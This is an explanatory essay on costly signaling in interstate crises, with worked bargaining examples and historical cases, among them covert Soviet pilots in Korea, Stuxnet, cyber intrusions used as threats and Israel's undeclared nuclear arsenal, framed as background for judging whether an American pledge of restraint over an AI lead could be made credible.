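Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Kennedy's quarantine tied his hands, because he had announced it on television, and it also required the navy to keep ships at sea for as long as the crisis lasted. A state can use the same four kinds of cost to reassure a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether these costs could make an American promise not to abuse a lead in AI believable.

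### Do people read the signals this way?

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in an online experiment with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings.

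| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Large costs generally made the threat more believable, although the difference between a large installment cost and no cost could be due to chance. Small costs helped only when they were reducible. Quek suggests that a small payment may look half-hearted if the state could have paid more.

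A cost of zero should mean the same thing whatever kind of cost it is, yet the average ratings in the first column ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenarios must have affected the answers, so it is safer to compare ratings within a row than between rows.

An earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016), used experimental games to study sunk costs. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. But the players who received the signal were no more likely to give way than those who received a free threat. The signal cost only 2 on the same ten-point scale, which may have been too little to persuade them.

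Politicians' responses may fit the theory better. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how resolved these politicians thought a country was, and the Israeli public also responded to both.

The historical evidence is weaker. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats became less believable after the Cold War because drones, contractors and a volunteer army had reduced the sacrifice that using force required. By her count, 55 percent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. But this comparison rests on only 19 threats. Sechser, who reviewed the book, disputes three of the Cold War successes, and counting them as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27 percent. In one of the three,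 the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1972 to make it accept a ceasefire. North Vietnam then signed an agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier.

Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a state will use force if it would lose so little by doing so. Costly signaling theory requires only that a state lose a lot by making a false threat, even if it would lose little by fighting.

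### Why spending may fail to prove strength

These studies all measure whether a threat makes a state look willing to act. Proving that the state would win is harder. In the running example, suppose B doesn't know whether A has the secret weapon. A strong A has it and would win 80 percent of the time, while a weak A would win 50 percent. If A makes the largest demand that B would accept, it gets the following.

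| | B thinks A is weak | B thinks A is strong | Gain from looking strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak A** | 55, by settling | 85, by settling | 30 |
| **Strong A** | 75, by going to war | 85, by settling | 10 |

A weak state gains three times as much from looking strong as a strong state does, because the strong one can get 75 by fighting. Suppose A tries to prove its strength with a military parade that costs the same whether A is weak or strong. A weak A will pay up to 30 units to pass for strong, so the parade must cost at least 30 to discourage it. But a strong A would go to war rather than pay more than 10.

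Higher losses from war don't solve the problem. If each side lost 20 units by fighting, a strong A would accept 70 from a B that thought A was weak, and could get 100 from a B that thought A was strong. A strong A would gain 30 from looking strong, but so would a weak A, so a parade expensive enough to deter a weak A from holding it would also deter a strong A.

This holds more generally. If the strong and weak states would win with probabilities *p*<sub>s</sub> and *p*<sub>w</sub>, the weak one gains 100(*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>) by passing for strong. The strong one gains the smaller of that amount and the two sides' combined cost of war. The strong state never gains more than the weak one, so an expense that is equal for both cannot distinguish them.

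Spending is better evidence of resolve than of strength. A government that cares little about a territory won't pay much to get it, so one that pays a lot probably cares. But an army costs about the same to pay and feed whether it fights well or badly. The textbook chapter *Military Mobilizations and Costly Signals* finds that mobilizing troops can reveal a state's resolve but is less useful for showing how effective its forces are.

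A risk of war separates a strong A from a weak one, as it did when A's boldness was the only evidence. If A demands 85 and B refuses, war leaves a strong A only 10 units worse off than a deal would, but it leaves a weak A 40 units worse off. If B refuses at least three-quarters of the time, a weak A does no better by bluffing than by settling for 55. A strong A that demands 85 still averages up to 77.5, more than the 75 it would get by attacking without making a demand.

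B is willing to refuse that often because it expects 15 units whether it fights a strong A or concedes 85. A 75 percent chance of war is a very large risk to take for an honest demand. A could reduce the necessary risk to 70 percent by also spending 2 units, but a strong A would then average only 76, so it would rather save the money and accept the greater risk of war.

### Mobilizing troops

Mobilizing an army can also change who would win. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser find that compellent threats work better when the threatening state mobilizes forces. They conclude this is probably because the forces shift the local military balance, rather than because mobilizing makes it politically harder for the leader to back down.

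In a book on military threats, Slantchev models this kind of shift with a formula in which each side's chance of winning is its share of all the forces present. If states A and B each have 10,000 troops in a disputed area and A sends another 10,000, A's chance rises from 50 to 67 percent. In the running example, B would then concede about 72 units instead of 55. If each side already had 100,000 troops there, the same reinforcement would raise A's chance only to about 52 percent.

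B can see the extra troops, so it doesn't have to take A's word. B can also send more troops of its own, which would cancel some or all of the shift.

*Strength in Signals* (Post, 2014), an earlier master's thesis, reached a different conclusion about why such signals work. It found that targets complied more when a military signal tied the threatening state's hands, and that spending more on the signal made no difference. The later article is probably the better guide because it uses new data collected specifically to separate the political explanation from the military one. Spending by itself does not seem to persuade the target in either study.

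*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) makes a similar argument about deterrence. It is more skeptical of small tripwire forces than Altman is, and advises governments to send enough troops to change the local balance.

### Fighting with a handicap

A strong state might also prove its strength by making itself weaker. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, models states that deliberately reduce their own effectiveness in battle, on the reasoning that only a strong army can still fight well with a handicap.

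Suppose A publicly commits to keeping its bombers out of the war. A strong A relies mainly on its secret weapon, so its chance of winning falls only from 80 to 78 percent. A weak A needs the bombers, so its chance falls from 50 to 20 percent. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Reich.

If B thinks a handicapped A is strong, it will concede up to 83 units. A weak A can copy the handicap and demand 83, but if B refuses, the resulting war is worth only 15 to A. B therefore needs to refuse only about 41 percent of the time to make bluffing unprofitable, compared with 75 percent without the handicap. A strong A averages about 79 units, slightly more than it would without the handicap, even though it has given up its bombers.

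In Reich's model, stronger states choose larger handicaps, and larger handicaps are more likely to make the other side give way. Some risk of war has to remain, because a weak state would take on a handicap too if it knew it would never have to fight.

The method depends on finding a handicap that hurts a weak state more than a strong one. If A needed the bombers to deliver its secret weapon, giving them up would instead hurt a strong A more. B would also have to know enough about both kinds of army to recognise a suitable handicap, which would be hard if it had never heard of the weapon.

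### Showing what a weak state could not copy

Demonstrating a capability avoids this problem if a state that lacks it can't put on the same demonstration. Slantchev stresses that a demonstration doesn't have to be expensive to be convincing. A weak state can't copy it, however much it is willing to pay. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this kind of evidence an "index", meaning evidence the sender can't easily manipulate.

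Slantchev's best example is a medieval siege in Syria. The Saracens were attacking a castle held by the Knights of Saint John and, after several failures, dug a tunnel under the keep. They invited the defenders to inspect it. The defenders' own engineers reported that the keep would collapse if the Saracens set fire to the tunnel, and the garrison surrendered. The Saracens let them leave unharmed.

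The garrison didn't have to trust the Saracens' description of the tunnel, because their own engineers had examined it. The tunnel was apparently finished by the time the Saracens showed it to them. Showing it earlier might have been a mistake, if the garrison had still had time to dig towards it and attack the miners.

In a better-known story, Israeli aircraft dropped paint on Egypt's Aswan Dam during the 1973 war to show that they could have destroyed it. Slantchev tells it as fact in his lecture notes, but in his book he calls it apocryphal and says he couldn't verify it.

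In the running example, suppose a demonstration reduces a strong A's payoff by 2 units and a weak A can't perform it at all. Once B sees the demonstration, it knows A is strong and concedes 85, so A nets 83 without risking a war. If B also learns enough to cut A's chance of winning to 75 percent, it concedes only 80 and A nets 78, still more than the 75 A would get from a secret attack. The demonstration stops being worthwhile if A's chance of winning falls below 72 percent.

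Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to demonstrations of this kind. They have usually assumed that states hide their capabilities, or show them off only to gain prestige or signal resolve. But military strength can be hard to judge, so a state may have to demonstrate a capability before that capability can deter anyone.

An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists parades, press coverage and demonstrations to foreign defence attachés as ways to show military capabilities. These provide different amounts of evidence. A missile in a parade could be a mock-up, but an attaché who watches a missile hit a target learns something about how it performs.

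Military operations also provide evidence, even when nobody intends them as demonstrations. An article on War on the Rocks warns that an army's past performance can strongly influence how well others expect it to fight in future. A state that has just fought badly may therefore need a more convincing demonstration than one that has just won.

Cyber weapons are especially hard to demonstrate without helping the rival patch its systems. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) therefore model cyber deterrence by assuming that a defender can describe its ability to retaliate but not demonstrate it. They find that the defender can't always convey its true ability this way, for the same reason that Japan couldn't in 1904.

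### How demonstrations mislead

A demonstration proves only that a state could do what the observers saw, under the conditions in which they saw it. The state staging it usually controls those conditions. It might test a missile against a target that follows a known course, or hide a radio beacon in the target for the missile to home in on. Observers can guard against this by choosing the target themselves or examining it beforehand, as the engineers examined the tunnel.

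Even an honest test may succeed by luck. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A has the secret weapon. A state with the weapon passes a test 90 percent of the time, and a state with only a crude prototype passes 30 percent of the time. B should raise its estimate to 25 percent after one success, 50 percent after two, and 75 percent after three. As before, B will concede 75 units only if its estimate reaches about two-thirds, so A needs three successes in a row.

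This calculation assumes that each test gives the prototype a fresh chance to fail. If A is cheating with a hidden beacon, the same trick will work every time, so further successes add no evidence.

B must also know about any failed tests. If A can test in secret and publish only a success, a state with the prototype has a 97 percent chance of having a success to publish after ten attempts, so B should learn almost nothing from a film of a perfect hit. A could make the test more informative by announcing it in advance, although that would also make any failure public. Letting observers see more would help rule out tricks, but it could also help B develop a countermeasure, unless A could prove the result by a method that kept the weapon hidden, such as a cryptographic proof.

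A weapon that works in a test may also fail at the scale of a war. If A sinks a target ship with one missile, B doesn't learn how many missiles A has, how quickly it can build more, or how they would perform against a fleet that jams them and shoots back. Hecker made a similar objection in 2004, when his hosts wanted him to conclude from a jar of plutonium that they had a nuclear deterrent.

Alexander the Great benefited from this kind of mistaken inference in 327 BC, when he besieged a cliff fortress in Sogdiana, in Central Asia. The defenders had plenty of food and told him that only soldiers with wings could capture it. Alexander offered a prize to climbers who reached the summit above the fortress. Thirty died on the way up, but more than two hundred reached the top and planted flags. Alexander told the defenders that he had found his men with wings.

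The defenders surrendered. They could see that Alexander's men had climbed the cliff, and they suspected that there were more climbers than there really were and that the climbers were fully armed. Without a closer look, the defenders could have found out only by fighting.

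## Sending a message through covert action

Alexander displayed his climbers openly to the whole garrison, but a state can also reveal a capability to its adversary while hiding it from others. In March 1969, President Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. He hid the raids from the American public and most of Congress, but he couldn't hide them from the North Vietnamese, who didn't protest publicly, because they denied having troops there.

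*Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) cites the bombing as a sign that leaders use covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. An operation is covert if the government behind it hides or denies its role. The local allies it helps and the adversary it harms tend to notice anyway.

### Why an adversary might believe a covert signal

The adversary has to understand the message before believing it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that rival governments watch each other's secret operations closely enough to share a rough sense of what different moves mean. For example, sending guns to a rebel group that previously received only money shows greater commitment.

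They give three reasons to treat a covert operation as a costly signal. The operation uses up money and weapons that the state can't recover, it may provoke the adversary into escalating, and it can damage the leader politically if opponents at home find out.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the argument persuasive overall but notes that open intervention usually involves more of the same costs and risks, so the adversary might take secrecy as a sign of weakness. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 open ones. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, American officials knew an invasion was more likely to succeed but thought the stakes too low to justify one.

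Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that the adversary considers what else the state could realistically have done. Suppose the adversary, B, thinks the state, A, is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. B expects a half-hearted A to act covertly 40 percent of the time and otherwise do nothing. B expects a determined A to intervene openly 70 percent of the time and covertly 20 percent. If B then discovers a covert operation, it should lower its estimate that A is determined from 50 to 33 percent. But if A cannot realistically intervene openly, and a determined A would act covertly 90 percent of the time, the same operation should raise B's estimate from 50 to 69 percent.

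Even then, B has learned mainly that A is willing to act covertly. Many threats require A to show that it would also fight openly, and O'Rourke asks how a covert operation could show that.

### Soviet pilots in the Korean air war

From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jet fighters from bases in China against American aircraft over North Korea. The jets carried Chinese or North Korean markings. The pilots had orders to stay away from the sea and the front line, where the Americans might capture them if they were shot down.

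Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) examines this case. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), reviewer John Schuessler reports an estimate that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews, served in the air war. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, though air forces often overcount their victories.

American intelligence soon detected the Soviet pilots. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that describe a "de facto air war" between United Nations forces and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily combat.

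Neither government told its public about the Soviet pilots. Their role became known in the early 1990s through interviews with former pilots and access to Soviet archives, according to Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*. Declassified American documents then showed that Washington had known about the pilots and deliberately kept the secret.

Carson explains the silence as a way to limit escalation. If President Truman had announced that Russians were shooting down Americans, he would have faced demands to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would then have had to defend their pilots openly or withdraw them under American pressure. By saying nothing, both governments could keep fighting over North Korea without having to explain why they weren't fighting elsewhere. Carson calls this collusion, although it was mostly tacit.

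In Carson's account, the Americans could infer from the covert operation that Moscow cared enough about North Korea to risk its pilots but wanted to avoid a wider war. Moscow could infer from Washington's silence that the Americans wanted to avoid one too. Covert action is therefore poorly suited to threatening all-out war, because hiding the operation suggests that the state running it doesn't want one.

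The Americans also learned about Soviet capability from the fighting. In October 1951, MiGs shot down several B-29 bombers in daylight, and the US Air Force switched its B-29 raids to night. The Americans could judge the MiG-15 from their own losses, whether or not Moscow admitted who was flying it.

By Carson's count, his theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. But Schuessler suspects that it fits only wars the major powers could accept losing, and doubts that it would apply to an American war with China over Taiwan. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, notes that an operation must be fairly small to stay covert. China could not have driven the Americans out of North Korea with a force small enough to keep hidden.

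A government may continue to deny an operation after almost everyone knows about it. Carson calls this an open secret and thinks the denial still signals restraint. Experimental evidence on whether denial helps is mixed. *Denying the Obvious* finds that denials significantly affect how people react to an attack, but an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect. Carson also warned, in an interview with E-International Relations, that a government may be more willing to intervene in the future if it expects its rival to keep the secret.

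### American aid to the Afghan resistance

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the CIA sent weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. At first it supplied mainly Soviet-designed weapons, which the fighters could plausibly have captured. American officials feared that more obvious help would provoke a Soviet attack on Pakistan.

In March 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that authorised more sophisticated weapons for the Afghan resistance. As the foreign-policy analyst Christopher Preble explains, it also changed the goal from harassing Soviet forces to driving them out, while the administration still concealed some of what it was doing. In September 1986 the resistance shot down Soviet helicopters near Jalalabad with American Stinger missiles, which nobody could mistake for captured Soviet weapons.

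By then the aid was an open secret, and the press covered it extensively. Carson thinks the coverage made escalation harder to control but reassured Americans who wanted a firm response. Soviet commanders could tell without press reports that their opponents' weapons had improved. Using declassified documents on Afghanistan and Angola, Carson and Yarhi-Milo find that adversaries and local allies noticed covert shipments of weapons and drew conclusions about the sender's resolve.

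It is much harder to show that the message made the Soviet Union leave Afghanistan. The weapons also killed Soviet soldiers and destroyed aircraft, which would have mattered even if Moscow had learned nothing about American resolve. Soviet leaders had been looking for a way to withdraw since 1985, before the first Stingers arrived, and their last troops left in February 1989.

### Stuxnet

Soviet pilots responded to the Stinger by flying higher and using flares, but the missile remained dangerous. A cyber weapon is far more likely to lose its effectiveness once the target knows about it.

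Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged the uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, so the damage looked like mechanical failure. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) notes that Stuxnet is widely credited with slowing Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon before it was discovered in 2010. Until then, it was brute force and couldn't coerce Iran, because Iran didn't know that anyone was attacking.

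The discovery of Stuxnet, a covert cyberattack, demonstrated the capability behind it. *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture* (2017), testimony to Congress by the cyberwar researcher Martin Libicki, argues that any country credited with Stuxnet has shown impressive ability, whether or not it deserves the credit. Other governments therefore had some reason to believe President Obama when he claimed in 2015 that the United States was "still the best at this".

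But Microsoft patched the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had exploited, and Iran replaced the broken centrifuges. The demonstration didn't deter Iran from acting, either. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, thinks Iran almost certainly attacked American banks' websites in retaliation for Stuxnet.

### What a successful intrusion proves

*Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (Libicki, 2013) examines how a state might deliberately show off its cyberweapons. The most obvious way, according to a passage quoted in *Hacking for Changing* (Harris, 2013), is to break into the adversary's system, "leave a calling card" and hope that the news reaches national leaders. The adversary then knows that someone got into that system once. But making a system fail is much harder than stealing information from it, and a failure is of little use in a war if technicians can fix it within the hour.

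In the running example, suppose A would win 80 percent of the time if it could shut down B's air defences, and 50 percent otherwise. A breaks into the air defence network and leaves a message. B fixes the flaw and thinks A has a 50 percent chance of getting in again, a 60 percent chance of making the network fail if it does, and then a 50 percent chance of keeping the network down long enough to matter. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance that the attack would work in a war. B now puts A's chance of winning at 54.5 percent and will concede just under 60 units, compared with 55 before the break-in. If A really can shut down the network, it will still hold out for 75.

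Repeating the intrusion helps, because it shows that fixing one flaw didn't keep A out. If a second break-in convinces B that A is 90 percent likely to get in again, B will concede about 63. But B still won't know whether A could make the network fail. As Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* notes in summarising Libicki's study, an intrusion may be frightening enough if B can't tell the difference between breaking into the network and being able to make it fail. If B assumed that A could shut down the network at will, it would concede up to 85.

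A successful cyberattack on one target is also weak evidence that an attack on another would work. A missile that can hit one building can hit others within range, but a cyberattack depends on the particular software and how its owner runs it. Libicki points out that even the attackers can't be sure what they can do to a system until they have broken into it. He thinks a leader already inclined to take risks will find it easy to assume that the next attack will fail.

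The cost of a good defence also limits what A can gain from a cyber threat. If B could secure its network for 6 units, it would have no reason to concede more than 6 to prevent an attack. B might also decide that it could disconnect the network in a war or manage without it.

Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, suggest that a state give up one cyber weapon to prove it has more. State A would privately tell state B about a flaw in B's systems that B hadn't found, and make a demand without exploiting the flaw. B could fix the flaw, but would then worry about others A might know. As with a private verbal threat, B could also give in without its public finding out.

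A state with many such weapons can spare one more easily than a state with only one, so the method is harder to copy than a parade, which takes the same effort from every state. But a weak A might still bluff if its only exploit is worth 8 units to it and giving it up would persuade B to concede 20. Neuman and Poznansky also warn that A may accidentally expose other weapons that rely on the same point of entry. They expect cyber threats to win only modest concessions, and observe that the United States would not give up Hawaii to prevent a blackout.

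A state loses less by revealing a method that will soon be obsolete. *Is Warfare Becoming More Performative?* (Spector 2025) describes how Ukraine revealed that it had hidden drones in commercial trucks to attack Russian bombers in June 2025. Russia will now watch for such trucks, but Ukraine's drone methods change every few months anyway. Spector thinks the publicity was probably worth the loss, though it is difficult to know how leaders in Moscow interpreted it.

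### How covert messages go wrong

The target may not know who sent the message. This doesn't matter if the attacker only wants the target to distrust its own networks, but the target can't comply with a demand if it doesn't know who is making it. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, War on the Rocks, 2016) points out that attackers can solve this problem by claiming responsibility. The Syrian Electronic Army, for example, put its logo on websites it had hacked. By contrast, China denied breaking into the US government's personnel records, and American officials acknowledged Stuxnet only anonymously.

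Going public can also make it harder for a government to back down. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) gives the example of American officials who publicised plans to target Russian leaders with information warfare, hoping to deter interference in the 2020 election.

The target may also mistake an attack for an accident. If the United States did sabotage North Korean missiles, as press reports allege, North Korean engineers may have blamed some of the failures on their own mistakes. The better an attacker hides its sabotage, the more likely the target is to see it as an accident.

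Conversely, a target can see a message where nobody meant to send one. An article on War on the Rocks recounts a report that American spies accidentally cut off Syria's internet in 2012. The Syrian government, in the middle of a civil war, could easily have taken the outage for a deliberate attack.

In July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Libicki writes that Iran's leaders took this as a sign that the United States was about to intervene on Iraq's side, and that this was an important reason they agreed to end the war. Iran was also exhausted and had recently suffered serious defeats, so it might have accepted a ceasefire anyway.

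## Being known without declaring it: Israel's nuclear weapons

A state can also let others find out about a capability without ever admitting to it. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but almost every government believes it does. The historian Avner Cohen calls this policy opacity. This policy looks like an exception to the rule that a secret weapon can't deter anyone. A blog post about a Columbia University seminar, *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), calls Israel a particular puzzle, because under the usual logic of deterrence a strong state should show its strength.

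### From Dimona to the 1969 understanding

In 1958 Israel secretly began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) recounts that the United States did not work out the site's purpose until December 1960. American teams then visited Dimona regularly to check that Israel wasn't making weapons, but the Israelis hid their work well. By late 1966 Israel could build a bomb, but it decided not to test one.

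Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an American assistant secretary of defense, discussed what this meant with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Warnke thought a country introduced nuclear weapons simply by having them. Rabin argued that it also had to test them and declare them publicly. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an arsenal and still keep its promise, as long as it didn't test or declare the weapons. Warnke said years later that this conversation was when he realised Israel already had the bomb.

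In 1969 several senior officials in the new Nixon administration wanted to stop the Israeli programme and considered withholding deliveries of F-4 Phantom jets, but Nixon didn't want to use the jets as leverage. On September 26 he met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. No record of their conversation has surfaced. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible, according to *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American records. The White House then stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin said that Israel would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the White House later ended the visits to Dimona.

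The United States had its own reasons to keep quiet. The State Department had warned Nixon that if Israel became known as a nuclear power, most of the world would hold the United States responsible. In 1975 the department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

### How each audience came to believe

American officials relied mostly on intelligence. Israel had bought huge quantities of uranium, its air force had carried out exercises that seemed to involve nuclear weapons, and it was preparing to deploy the Jericho, a ballistic missile. But in 1969 officials still didn't know whether Israel had a finished bomb or only the parts for one. They had fewer doubts about its resolve. In a July 1969 memorandum quoted in the History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, Henry Kissinger,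 the national security adviser, told Nixon that Israel was probably more likely than almost any other country to use its nuclear weapons.

How Arab governments learned of the arsenal is less clear, but they did not need a declaration either. The Egyptian presidents Gamal Abdel Nasser and Anwar Sadat had both publicly acknowledged Israel's nuclear weapons before the 1973 war, according to *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973*, a study by Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) for the American research organisation CNA.

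In October 1973 Egypt deployed Soviet-made Scud missiles, which Israel feared might carry nuclear warheads. On or about October 17, according to sources that Colby and colleagues consider credible, the Israeli chief of staff ordered a missile battery to deploy without camouflage. He reportedly expected Soviet satellites to detect it and Soviet analysts to assume that the missiles could carry nuclear weapons. Israel could show Moscow its capability this way without publicly admitting to it.

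The public learned about Israel's nuclear weapons from the press. In April 1976 *Time* magazine reported that Israel had 13 atomic bombs. The most detailed evidence came in October 1986 from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, who gave the London *Sunday Times* photographs he had taken inside the plant. Experts the newspaper consulted concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had supposed. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The government still confirmed nothing about the arsenal, but prosecuting him made his account hard to dismiss as an invention.

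Much of this evidence was persuasive because Israel had tried to suppress it. An Israeli announcement in 1969 could have been a bluff, but a country that was only bluffing would have had little reason to buy uranium in secret.

### The alleged nuclear alert of 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights, in territory Israel had captured in 1967. By the next day Syrian forces held more than half of the Golan, and Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the survival of the state.

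In his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that Israel armed its nuclear missiles and aircraft on October 8 and used the alert to blackmail the United States into sending weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yom Kippur War* (2022) still states as fact that Meir put Israel's nuclear forces on high alert. But most authors who repeat the story rely on rumours or unnamed sources (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The exception is William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on Nixon's National Security Council staff.

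Quandt remembers seeing, sometime between October 7 and 9, an intelligence report that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He assumed this involved nuclear weapons, because the missiles were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary explosives. Colby and colleagues searched American archives for the report and couldn't find it, and James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, didn't recall it. Colby and colleagues still believe Quandt, because he had access to such material and has told the same story for over 20 years.

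They conclude that Israel probably did ready some nuclear forces, but as a precaution and not as a message. They also think Dayan proposed going further on October 7, when he apparently asked Meir to let the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission prepare a nuclear "demonstration". Two other ministers objected, and Meir refused. An aide to one of those ministers gave this account, having waited outside the room and heard about the discussion afterwards.

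Colby and colleagues found no sign that the readiness report affected American policy. They point out that the airlift of weapons to Israel did not begin in earnest until October 13, several days after the report. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Quandt also says that Nixon had agreed by the end of October 9 to replace Israel's losses. The minutes of the main crisis committee are better evidence because they don't mention Israeli nuclear activity at all, although officials might have kept such a sensitive subject out of them.

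*The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, an article from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, disputes even the precautionary alert. It argues that Israel did not manipulate its nuclear forces at all, and that doing so would probably have changed how other countries saw the situation. But the article and the CNA study agree that Israel made no nuclear threat in the first days of the war, so any influence its weapons had then would have come from what other governments already believed.

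Quandt thinks Israel's nuclear weapons influenced Washington. American officials knew that a desperate Israel might turn to them, which in his view gave Israel "a kind of blackmail potential" without it having to make a threat.

### Did Egypt and Syria limit their aims?

Israel's nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking, but both governments fought for limited aims. Egypt planned to cross the canal and hold a strip of the Sinai desert, and Syria planned to retake the Golan. Neither plan required invading Israel's pre-1967 territory. Historians disagree about whether the nuclear weapons were one reason the two governments limited their aims.

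The political scientist Shlomo Aronson argues that Arab planners may have feared that Israel might use nuclear weapons to defend its pre-1967 borders, and that an attack on Israeli towns could make it panic. Sadat reportedly told the Israeli defence minister Ezer Weizman in 1977 that he had never meant to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". The account is second-hand, and Sadat might have meant Israel's conventional forces.

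Yair Evron, another scholar of Israeli strategy, disagrees. He argues that Sadat didn't take nuclear weapons into account because he never expected to get further than the mountain passes 30 to 40 kilometres east of the canal. Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, and a small victory would be enough for that. On this reading, Egypt would have fought the same war against an Israel without nuclear weapons.

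Colby and colleagues try to reconcile the two views. They think Sadat probably paid the weapons little attention while planning, because he assumed that Israel would use them only if its existence was in danger, and he didn't intend to endanger it. But that assumption could have limited what he was willing to plan. Egypt's security archives remain closed, so nobody can check.

The Syrian case is weaker. Syrian forces stopped advancing on the Golan on October 7 with daylight left, and the military historian Martin van Creveld speculated that Israel might have hinted at its nuclear weapons. Colby and colleagues list several simpler explanations, including heavy casualties, fuel shortages and orders to wait for more troops.

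### Missile attacks in 1991 and since 2024

Iraq and Iran later fired missiles at Israeli cities, though both believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Iraq launched about 40 Scuds during the 1991 Gulf War. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. It fired several hundred more in June 2025, after Israel attacked its nuclear sites and military commanders.

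These attacks are good evidence that Israel's arsenal does not deter conventional missile fire. Defenders of opacity reply that the arsenal was never meant to, and that the attacker held something back each time. Iraq, for example, had chemical weapons but put only conventional warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel. But the United States had also threatened Iraq with severe consequences, and Iraq's chemical warheads may not have worked well. Saddam Hussein may have wanted only to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition against him. Iran had no nuclear weapons to hold back, and it had reason to fear Israeli and American conventional forces.

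*Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy written after that year's Israeli and American operations against Iran, calls Israel's nuclear weapons essential for deterring nuclear threats and says they could in principle deter some non-nuclear ones.

A declaration probably wouldn't have prevented the missile attacks. Iraq and Iran had little doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons, but they doubted that Israel would use them in response to conventional missiles, and a declaration would not have changed that.

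### When doubt can replace weapons

Israel's rivals are nearly certain about its arsenal, but ambiguity can also protect a state that has no weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power first chooses whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then chooses whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack; a hawk, who wants to attack whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, who would attack an unarmed state but normally not an armed one.

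In the model, an armed small power may hide its weapons even though showing them could scare off opportunists. The big power also fears that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning that he might share the weapons with terrorists. If the big power would take a display of weapons as a sign of craziness, the display invites an attack. The model has another equilibrium in which the small power always reveals its weapons, so it shows that hiding them can make sense but doesn't establish that states will do it.

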